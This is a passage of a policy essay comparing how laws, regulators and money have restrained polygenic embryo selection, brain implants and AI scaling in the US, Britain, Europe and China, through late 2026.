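Embryos had almost nothing to do with this dispute. AABB, an association for blood banks and transfusion medicine, had joined the opponents because it feared the cost to laboratories and the effect on patient care. In 2022, Congress had declined to give the FDA explicit authority over such tests. The rule might not have covered a company that only analyses a data file, and embryo scores were on sale for years before the FDA proposed it. Even so, the episode fits poorly with a simple version of the gatekeeper view, because the FDA wanted to regulate these tests and the courts ruled that the authority to do so lay elsewhere.

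Laboratories must still meet federal quality standards (Morgan Lewis, *Federal Court Blocks FDA's Final Rule on LDTs*, 2025). Inspectors can check whether a laboratory reads DNA correctly under those standards, but they don't check whether a score built from that DNA predicts anything useful.

New York State may be an exception within the country. In November 2025 Nucleus put more than 1,000 advertisements in New York City's subway cars, some claiming that "IQ is 50% genetic", although it reportedly could not offer its service in the state, according to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025). This is probably because New York's health department reviews many laboratory tests before companies may use them on samples from the state. If so, one state office prevented the company from selling a service that it could still advertise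 to millions of people.

Elsewhere the remaining checks are mild. If the profile *Nucleus Genomics* on the job site Simplify is right, the advertising industry's own watchdog found some of Nucleus's claims about IQ and disease misleading in September 2026, and an appeal was to follow. The watchdog can't take a product off the market. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reported that in early December Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence.

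Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, argue that the leading embryo-selection companies are American because the United States has no rules. Venture capital must also be part of the reason. If demand for IVF alone determined where these companies were based, we would expect them to be in China, where clinics carried out about 1.1 million cycles in 2019, compared with 182,000 in the United States, according to a table in Ishii (2026), *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*.

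### Britain, Germany and France

British law, by contrast, prohibits testing embryos except for the purposes listed in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, confirmed in September 2025 that polygenic scoring fits none of them. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, explains why in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*. To test for a disease, a clinic must show a "particular risk" of it, which normally means that the patients or their relatives are known carriers. The embryo must also face a significant risk of a serious condition. A slightly higher risk of diabetes in middle age does not qualify, and neither does intelligence, because it is not a medical condition.

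Julia Chain, who chairs the authority, said in *HFEA Chair Julia Chain on what genomics mean for fertility treatment* that polygenic testing assesses how likely a condition is, not whether it is present. A clinic that offered it would risk its licence and possibly criminal charges, according to the Genomics Education Programme, which trains health service staff.

German law is stricter in form. Section 3a of the Embryo Protection Act makes testing an embryo's genes before transfer a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Doctors may test only if the parents' genes create a high risk of serious hereditary disease, or if they are looking for damage that will probably end in stillbirth or miscarriage. An ethics commission must approve each case. France's public health code allows testing when a couple is highly likely to have a child with an especially grave and incurable genetic disease,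 and doctors must first identify the responsible anomaly in the family. A polygenic score adds up thousands of variants, so there is no single anomaly to identify.

Neither statute mentions polygenic scores. Martschenko and Trejo call the practice banned outright in both countries, while Ishii, who reviewed the rules of ten countries, says only that Germany and France "probably" do not permit it. Ishii says the same of China, Japan, Spain, Italy and Australia, and thinks Russia might allow scoring for some highly heritable diseases. The difference between a ban and a probable ban matters little to a clinic, because when the law lists what doctors may do, a company with a new test has to persuade someone to extend the list. An American company can start selling the test and deal with any objections later.

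This contrast is the best evidence for the gatekeeper view, since the technique is the same everywhere. Greater American tolerance for experiments on embryos is an unlikely explanation, because Congress has refused since 1996 to fund research that destroys them.

The British case fits the blame part of the theory less well. An anonymous reply to Thompson, BioNews' *PGT-P in the UK*, shows that the HFEA has often let clinics go ahead on weak evidence. In October 2019 its scientific advisers gave a red rating to a test that counts an embryo's chromosomes, because they saw no proof of benefit and some evidence of harm. Clinics kept offering it, and by July 2023 the advisers rated it green for reducing miscarriage in most patients. British clinics also froze women's eggs for years while American doctors still called the method experimental.

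A regulator driven by fear of blame would have stopped both embryo selection and brain implants. In Britain, the Act's list of permitted reasons for testing embryos rules out polygenic scoring, and officials can't add to the list on their own. The HFEA has told ministers that parts of the Act are out of date and has proposed changes. Parliament wrote the list after long moral argument, so part of the gatekeeper's apparent effect comes from an older moral decision that it now enforces.

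Gatekeepers can also loosen their rules. Germany and Italy once prohibited all genetic testing of embryos, Ishii notes, but both relaxed their bans after court rulings or public debate. A Berlin doctor reported himself to prosecutors for testing embryos, and Germany's highest criminal court upheld his acquittal in 2010. The legislature then allowed the narrow exceptions described above. Couples at risk of passing on terrible diseases, who were sympathetic and easy to identify, gained access to testing, while parents who want a taller child have not.

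### Sending the file abroad

Some British patients have used the same loophole as Nucleus. Clinics may lawfully count an embryo's chromosomes, and the latest versions of that test often sequence the embryo's genome. Patients have asked for the data, sent it to American companies for scoring and told their clinic which embryo they want, according to BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*. Cristina Hickman, an embryologist who founded a London clinic, alerted the regulator to the practice in late 2025.

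Thompson replies that a clinic may not act on such results, wherever the analysis took place. One standard licence condition bars a clinic from transferring an embryo that has undergone a genetic test without the authority's express permission. In *Genetics* (2025), a written answer to a question about overseas screening, the health minister Baroness Merron repeated that polygenic testing is unlawful. But no law stops a couple from having the analysis or the whole treatment done abroad.

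The rule is hard to enforce because it depends on what the doctor knows. A patient can ask for embryo number one without giving a reason. Hickman doubts, probably rightly, that any judge would order a clinic to transfer number three instead.

The regulator's other option is to keep the data from patients. Thompson argues that information a clinic cannot lawfully use in treatment is not the patient's personal data, so patients have no automatic right to it. The reply in BioNews disputes this. Data protection law generally gives people access to genetic data about themselves, but neither the courts nor the data protection regulator has settled whether an embryo's genome counts as its parents' data, and the ban's strength may depend on the answer.

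Nobody has published a count of these patients. Anyone who uses the route needs IVF and a clinic that releases the data, and some will also pay Herasight's $50,000. The British ban therefore probably stops most people, while a few with money and determination get around it. Many more people would have to use the route to change how intelligent the next generation is.

### The geneticists' objections and the companies' replies

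Professional societies in Europe and the United States oppose selling the scores. At the end of 2021, the European Society of Human Genetics called their clinical use unproven and unethical, and ESHRE, Europe's main society for reproductive medicine, endorsed that position. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) concluded that the practice had "moved too fast with too little evidence". In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) published *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*, which advises fertility clinics not to offer the scores outside supervised research. It rejects selection for traits such as intelligence so firmly that it declines to discuss it.

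The society's best argument concerns how companies present their numbers. Choosing among embryos might cut the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%, which sounds impressive. But only about 0.34% of Americans have the disease, so the reduction is

$$0.35 \times 0.34\% \approx 0.12 \text{ percentage points},$$

or roughly one case avoided in every 840 children. The committee adds that many rounds of IVF produce too few embryos to rank, and that patients who reject embryos over small differences in risk may end up with no baby at all.

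For common diseases the argument is weaker. In Astral Codex Ten's example, about 30% of people develop type 2 diabetes, and Genomic Prediction's figures imply that choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five reduces this to about 20%, or one case avoided in ten children. Lencz and colleagues calculated that discarding only the embryos with very high risk scores achieves little, whereas picking the embryo with the lowest score can reduce a disease's risk substantially if there are enough embryos.

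Embryo selection depends on whether genetic scores work between siblings. Researchers build a score by comparing people from many families, so it picks up differences in region and social class as well as genes. Embryos from one couple share that background, so the score loses some of its apparent accuracy when parents use it to choose among them. Herasight accused a competitor, Genomic Prediction, of reporting results between families instead of within them. In *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, Herasight bases its own case on validated scores for 17 diseases and agrees with critics that customers can't judge a company that hides its methods. It also reports that selecting among five embryos can cut diabetes risk by 47% for a European family but only 29% for an African family.

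People with ties to Genomic Prediction have answered the societies in print. Laurent Tellier, one of its founders, and his colleagues wrote to the European geneticists' journal with a "scientific refutation" of the geneticists' statement. *Reply to Letter by Tellier et al* (2022), the geneticists' response, summarises the complaint that the statement cited an unrepresentative set of papers and so misreported both the scientific consensus and the technology's potential. Two years later, five people who worked for the company or held its shares published *Correspondence on "Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection"* (Widen, Lello and colleagues, 2024) in the American college's journal.

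The companies' claim that selection can reduce some risks is better supported than their estimates of how much it reduces them. Nobody can test the predictions on children chosen this way until those children are old enough to develop the diseases, and the oldest are about five or six.

Expert disapproval of embryo scores is similar in the United States and Britain, but only the British gatekeeper can enforce it. A year after ASRM (2025) announced that the scores were not ready for clinical use, American companies were still selling them. Nucleus claims to work with more than 170 IVF clinics worldwide. ASRM also accepts testing for single-gene diseases that begin in adulthood, and Ishii points out that a clinic could use the same reasoning to justify testing for late-onset polygenic disease, against the society's advice. Britain's HFEA relies on much the same scientific opinion as ASRM, but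 it can take away a clinic's licence, so British clinics do not offer the scores.

### How an implant reaches patients in the United States

Installing a brain implant requires opening the skull or threading the device through a blood vessel, so implants can't spread the way computer files can. American law also defines a medical device broadly enough to include anything intended to affect a function of the body, so a company selling a memory implant to healthy people could not avoid the FDA by saying the implant doesn't treat a disease.

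After tests on the bench and in animals, the company asks the FDA for an investigational device exemption, which lets it put an unapproved device into people for research. The ethics board at each hospital must also approve the study. The first study usually has only a handful of participants and mainly tests whether the device is safe and works as intended. A larger pivotal trial follows, and the company uses the results to apply for approval to sell the device. For a high-risk device, the FDA looks for reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, and weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury.

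A person who cannot move or speak may gain enormously from controlling a computer through a brain implant, so a regulator can accept some risk of bleeding or infection. A healthy person can already use a computer by hand, and would take the same surgical risk for a benefit nobody has yet shown. For that reason alone, regulators would reject most applications for enhancement, whatever they thought of enhancement in principle.

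The FDA has no objection in principle to devices for healthy people. It has approved breast implants for cosmetic surgery and lasers that let people stop wearing glasses. In both cases, companies could show a result that customers plainly wanted at a risk the agency would accept. No company has done this for a brain implant, so "no approved path" means that no brain implant for healthy people has yet passed the ordinary approval process.

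### Neuralink, Synchron and the Chinese programmes

Neuralink is the clearest example of this process shaping a company. Elon Musk has said since its early days that he wants to join human minds with AI, partly so that people are not left behind. Yet every human trial listed in Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* is for people who have lost an ability. Two active trials aim to help people with paralysis control computers and robotic arms, and to help people who can barely speak communicate. A third, for people with severe loss of sight, has not started.

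The FDA allowed Neuralink to test its implant in people in May 2023, and surgeons placed the first one in January 2024. By late November 2026, Neuralink had more than 30 participants. According to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), the pivotal trial, called LINK, will study people with severe paralysis from ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and will follow them for up to 24 months. Silverman notes that the company has not said how many people will take part or when the trial will end. If the FDA wants the full two years of results, Neuralink is very unlikely to have an approved product before 2029.

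Synchron, Neuralink's best-known American rival, avoids open brain surgery by passing a mesh of electrodes through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. By 2025, ten people had received the device in early trials in Australia and the United States. That November, the company raised $200 million, partly to pay for a pivotal trial. Neuralink calls LINK the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain–computer interface in the United States. If that is correct, Synchron had not begun its own pivotal trial a year after raising the money.

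China has moved faster. Its regulator approved an implant for sale in March 2026, eight months before the FDA let Neuralink begin the trial that might lead to approval. Other Chinese groups are at an earlier stage. Researchers in Beijing had implanted a device called Beinao-1 in three patients by March 2025 and planned ten more that year.

China has a gatekeeper too, so its speed must come from how that gatekeeper behaves. The approved device sits on the brain's outer membrane, which makes it less risky than Neuralink's threads in the cortex and easier to approve. The Chinese government had also declared in 2025 that it wanted a leading brain–computer interface industry by 2030. An official in Beijing who delays a promising implant therefore obstructs a national plan, which raises $D$ in the formula above. The American process can also be permissive. The FDA refused Neuralink's first request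 but reversed that decision the following year, and the whole field is moving towards approval for patients.

Gatekeepers do not yet limit enhancement through brain implants, because today's implants offer healthy people nothing. The need for approval may still affect later development, since it gives a company that might have worked on memory in healthy people a good reason to choose another project. But work on treatments also funds electrodes and surgical robots that enhancement would need, and the FDA does not stop doctors from using devices beyond their approved uses.

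### Brain rights and brain data

Since 2021 several governments have made rules about neurotechnology, often in the name of "neurorights", such as a right to keep one's brain activity private. Most of these rules concern information, so they don't create new gatekeepers for brain implants.

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and advises against non-medical use in children, whose brains are still developing. It also warns against employers using brain data to monitor workers. The recommendation is not binding, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty unless its government passes a law.

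Chile went further in October 2021 by amending its constitution. Scientific and technological development must now respect people's physical and mental integrity, and the law must protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The Supreme Court applied the amendment in 2023 to Emotiv, an American company whose headset reads the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, had bought a headset and objected to the company keeping his data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete it and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

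In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Companies must generally tell people what they collect, and either get their consent or let them limit how the data is used. These duties are ordinary for a technology company and may raise costs slightly, but they don't prevent anyone from building a more powerful implant or putting it into a volunteer.

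Only Chile's amendment could come to restrain the technology itself, because it requires the legislature to set conditions for using such technology on people, and the court has already sent one product to the regulators. Everywhere else, stopping an implant is still up to the device regulator. A moratorium like the one Bublitz and colleagues want would change that for non-medical devices, but no government has adopted one.

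### Who builds the gate

The gatekeeper view explains the biological routes rather well. It accounts for the difference between Britain and the United States over embryo scores, which moral opposition alone does not explain, and for the choice of patients in Neuralink's trials. It also explains why AI systems face restrictions in fields that already have gatekeepers. A company that sells software to detect cancer in scans has to satisfy the FDA, while one that sells a general chatbot does not. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

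The problem with this view is that people had to create biology's gatekeepers, and usually did so after the technology arrived. In 1938, Congress first required companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about a hundred Americans. It gave the agency its main powers over medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive implant, had injured thousands of women. Britain's fertility authority opened in 1991, thirteen years after the birth of the first IVF baby. The United States had IVF over the same period and created no equivalent authority.

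The gatekeeper view therefore leaves open why IVF got a regulator and advanced AI did not. Parliament created its IVF regulator from nothing, and some legislature could have done the same for advanced AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the United States should have an agency to license the most capable systems, but Congress did not set one up. A defender of the gatekeeper view could reply that the IVF regulator came thirteen years after the first IVF birth, and that AI is only at the stage IVF had reached in the 1980s.

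But the two industries were in different positions. British fertility medicine was small in the 1980s, and in 1985 a bill to outlaw embryo research won a large majority at its first main vote in the House of Commons. Many of the scientists and doctors then wanted a regulator, because they much preferred licensing to a ban. They had set up their own voluntary licensing body before Parliament acted. AI companies have faced no comparable threat, and they have had far more money to resist one.

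## The view that money and rivalry decide: why AI scaling continued

The third explanation starts from the fact that AI companies have never been as weak as Britain's fertility doctors were in the 1980s. Its proponents think restraint lasts only where few people are strongly tempted to break it. Heritable editing was easy to forbid because almost nobody stood to gain from it soon. AI, by contrast, earns its developers money at every step, and governments fear that a rival will overtake them if they hold back.

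Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 online debate in which Matthew Barnett made this case. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed on what a pause would mean and whether it would help. When a reader pointed out that the world had avoided human cloning without becoming a police state, Barnett replied that several well-funded companies were trying hard to build general AI, and he didn't think any had ever tried as hard to clone humans. He also thought the payoff from AI would be larger and come much sooner. He estimated that cloning might cost tens of millions of dollars per person, while anyone with a trained AI system can copy it cheaply, so only one project has to succeed.

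Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would legally hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He doubted that such a pause could last without something like a world government, since countries can't even stop one another from becoming tax havens.

He later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Its founders go further, arguing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose. If they are right, the political filter hardly affects which route to greater intelligence arrives first. Luke Drago, co-founder of another start-up, Workshop Labs, replies that people can steer technology towards tools that assist workers instead of replacing them, though both he and Mechanize's founders have businesses that fit their positions.

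### What each route pays

The incentive depends on how much benefit a technology creates, how much of it the developer can keep, and how long the developer has to wait. If $B$ is the total benefit, $s$ the developer's share, $T$ the wait in years and $r$ the yearly return investors could get elsewhere, the developer's share is worth this much today:

$$\frac{sB}{(1+r)^T}$$

Suppose greater intelligence produces $1 million of benefit, the developer keeps 5%, and investors want 10% a year. If the benefit arrives in one year, as it might with a new AI model, the developer's share is worth about $45,000 today. If it arrives in 25 years, when a child edited as an embryo has grown up and started work, the share is worth about $4,600. Even that overstates the return, because no company could claim 5% of an adult's wages for having edited the embryo. Brain implants fall in between, because they benefit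 the patient immediately but require years of trials first.

Embryo selection doesn't fit this calculation well, because Herasight collects its $50,000 before the child is born, and the parents, rather than the company, wait for the results. Parents spend a great deal on their children without expecting it back, so the delay may not put them off. The company's main problem is the number of customers. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, and at most 3% come from IVF. If all those families bought Nucleus's $8,999 package, sales would be just under $1 billion a year. If every family having a baby bought it, sales would be about $32 billion, but nearly all of them would have to go through IVF first.

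AI companies spend far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October that for 2026 Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, a total of as much as $740 billion. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. But if every American family bought embryo scores, that market would be worth only about a seventh of what Amazon alone plans to spend.

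This spending is partly speculative. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash than they took in. Investors can tolerate this because each AI model brings in some revenue while the company works on the next, whereas an embryo-editing company has nothing to sell until it can offer a safe pregnancy.

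Some of this money is a result of lenient politics rather than a cause of it. Legal bans discourage investors in embryo editing, while no AI company has had to explain how it would get permission to train its next model. If governments had required a licence for large training runs in 2020, AI would probably have attracted less money, and the companies would now have smaller financial interests to defend.

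### Attempts to limit AI since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed. No major laboratory stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk signed and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter didn't even create a professional norm, because companies that ignored it lost nothing.

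California came closer to a real restraint. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have a safety plan before training and a way to shut the model down completely, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and ban on risky releases.

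New York's RAISE Act was also weakened. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban before she signed the bill that December. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the remaining duties. Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations must publish reports on each model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, though the public has no right to see these incident reports. Those with revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework.

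The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Amazon's planned spending on buildings and equipment for 2026 amounts to $3 million about every seven minutes. The state is still setting up enforcement. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, when Governor Hochul suggested that the state could later require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

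Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, supports the three states' approach on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That is a respectable reason for choosing disclosure, so the weakening of these bills doesn't prove that money decided the outcome, though the incentive view would predict it. Legislatures twice voted to stop some releases, but neither provision became law. None of the three statutes limits the size of the models a company can train.

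The federal government has mostly tried to weaken these state laws. In 2025 House Republicans proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither move stopped New York from opening its register. Congress is still debating what would replace the state rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports this position for the most powerful models. The Senate vote is hard to explain with a simple version of the incentive view, since several of the largest AI companies wanted relief from state laws and nearly every senator voted against it.

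The European Union has the strictest general law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue since August 2026. It can also require a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but the company could keep training the model and sell it elsewhere.

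The Act's well-known delays concern a different set of rules. In mid-2026 the EU postponed its requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Some now start in December 2027 and others in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

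American export controls limit scaling, but only abroad. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and in many cases the government has refused. Trump loosened the controls in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Amodei is asking Congress for three bills on chip controls, according to Mowshowitz. One, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips have gone.

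Local governments can also stop data centres. In August 2025 the city of St Charles, Missouri, halted new proposals for a year after residents objected to one, and other American towns and counties have adopted similar moratoria. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. The incentive view explains the disputes quite well, because neighbours put up with the noise and worry about their water and electricity bills, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. But a company that loses one site can usually look for another, so a local ban delays it and raises its expenses without limiting its models.

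In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. These are nearly the same two conditions the gene-editing summit set ten years earlier, but no government has adopted them for AI.

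In *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, debates the statement with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the government's AI plan. Ball objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would also cover systems people want, such as one that solves mathematical problems. He also thought researchers would have to build much of a superintelligent system to find out whether it was safe, so a ban with a research exception would give one approved group a monopoly. Tegmark complained that America regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence. He answered that the law needn't define superintelligence and could instead require companies to show independent experts that a system's harms were acceptably small, as drug companies do. This would create a gatekeeper for AI, which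 currently has none.

The table grades each measure on the five-step scale, counting only its effect on how large or capable a system a company may build.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it covers | Restraint on scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | No major laboratory complied | Training | Step 1, no rule |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety plans, shutdown and release | None, as it never became law |
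| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure | Step 1, no rule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure and registration | Step 1, no rule |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | Disclosure | Step 1, no rule |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Risk assessment and sale in the EU | Step 1 for training; the Commission can stop sales |
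| American chip export controls | In force, but looser since late 2025 | Computing power for some foreign developers | Step 4, licence |
| Local data-centre moratoria | In force in some towns and counties | Construction on particular sites | Step 5, but local and temporary |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | No government has adopted it | Training | Step 1, no rule |

### Rivalry with China

The export controls are the only national measure in the table that withholds computing power from AI developers, and their purpose is to slow a rival. The American government has therefore shown that it can restrict scaling, but so far it has chosen to do so only for foreign companies.

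According to the rivalry argument, a country that stops alone gives up military and economic power and gains little safety, because its rival builds the dangerous system anyway. How hard this problem is to solve depends on what each government wants most. If both would rather stop together than race, each mainly needs proof that the other has stopped, and a treaty with inspections might be enough. If each would rather lead alone than stop together, both will be tempted to cheat, and a treaty would also need penalties severe enough to deter cheating.

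It is hard to tell which describes the United States and China. The chip controls suggest that Washington wants to lead. The chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, according to Cognitive Revolution. His signature is weak evidence of his government's views, but it counts against the idea that nobody in China would consider stopping.

Amodei thinks American companies have room for some caution. He says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. So an American company's closest competitors are usually other American companies, and Congress could slow all of them at once without a treaty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the US government could already require such a slowdown, even with little time to set it up. The essay *On restraining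 AI development for the sake of safety* is also more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, though fairly pessimistic about both.

Rivalry did not weaken restraint in gene editing. China was ahead in editing embryos and producing edited babies, yet Congress kept renewing its rider, and China imprisoned He Jiankui. A more intelligent population would surely add to a country's power, but only after a generation, and nobody knew how to produce one. Rivalry seems to weaken restraint when leaders expect the advantage to arrive while they or their immediate successors are in office.

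### What the companies have done themselves

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is the rivalry argument applied to companies, and an example of a company weakening a promise that had become expensive to keep.

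In July more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI laboratories, including Amodei, asked the American government to help slow the whole field. Their letter, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, requested support for "an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. Critics called the letter naive about China and suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors. Others asked why people who could stop the work themselves wanted Washington to do it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in all of these criticisms.

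An employee or company can sincerely support limits on AI scaling while continuing to contribute to it. Anyone who stops alone bears the full loss and slows the field only slightly, while a rule for everyone spreads the loss and slows the field much more. Similarly, fishermen can sincerely vote for a quota even if each would keep fishing without one. But rules written by today's leading companies may also keep out new competitors, even if those companies are sincere.

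Then in November Anthropic did hold back alone. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, until January. It had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend) and better security against theft. In the explanation reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay. One commenter there adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. It is between a ninth and a quarter of the lead he claims over Chinese models.

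The delay is evidence against the strongest form of the incentive view, in which no company in a race ever slows down voluntarily. But the delay doesn't bind Anthropic, which chose its length and can end it at any time. Nine months before this brief stop, which it timed to suit itself, the company had given up its promise to stop under stated conditions. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the delay's purpose, points out that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence in order to persuade its competitors to behave better.

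*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the delay in an essay that followed one from September calling for a slowdown. Most of what he wants from a federal law, as listed in the new essay, concerns inspection, such as risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. But he also wants a speed limit to stop AI systems from taking over the work of improving AI, and some means of pacing the most advanced models. Either would be the first American rule to restrict scaling by American companies.

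OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also write that competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, so they plainly feel the pressures that the incentive view describes.

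A limit needs something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a passage has $N$ words and the model gave the word that actually came next at position $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}.$$

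A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. (In practice, companies use fragments of words.) Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement could set a minimum that nobody may go below without showing adequate safeguards.

The measure is simple, and companies already calculate it during pretraining. But much of a model's ability now comes from later training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, which can make it far more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay above the floor and keep improving its model. The companies would also have to agree on a secret test passage, since a model that has seen the passage in training will predict it very well.

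Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes its present effect, because OpenAI did not specify a number or anyone to enforce it. Still, two of the leading companies have now asked for a restraint that would apply to them. If the incentive view is correct, they will support it only as long as it also applies to their competitors.

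### Nuclear power and other hard cases

Of the very valuable technologies that were held back, nuclear power is the hardest for the incentive view to explain. Reactors can produce huge amounts of electricity without smoke or carbon dioxide, and France gets most of its electricity from them. Yet American nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for a planned three months. Its parliament then voted to close all the country's reactors, and the last three stopped in April 2023.

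Defenders of the view reply that no single actor could capture the gains from nuclear power. A power company gets about the same price for electricity from a reactor as from a coal plant. People who breathe cleaner air and countries that avoid some global warming pay it nothing extra. In the earlier formula, $B$ was enormous but $s$ was small, so nobody had a fortune to lose when governments turned against reactors. An AI developer, by contrast, can charge each customer directly.

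This explanation fits reactors that were never built better than it fits the ones Germany closed. Those belonged to large companies that were already running them and knew what they stood to lose. The companies went to court, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion in compensation. Public opposition still won, even though private companies had a lot to gain from keeping the plants open.

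A defender could answer that the rest of Germany's economy could cope with the decision because the country had coal, gas and wind to replace the reactors. That may be true, but it adds a condition to the theory, that the technology has no ready substitute. If supporters can add a condition whenever a valuable technology loses, the theory can't predict which technologies will lose, because it will fit any outcome.

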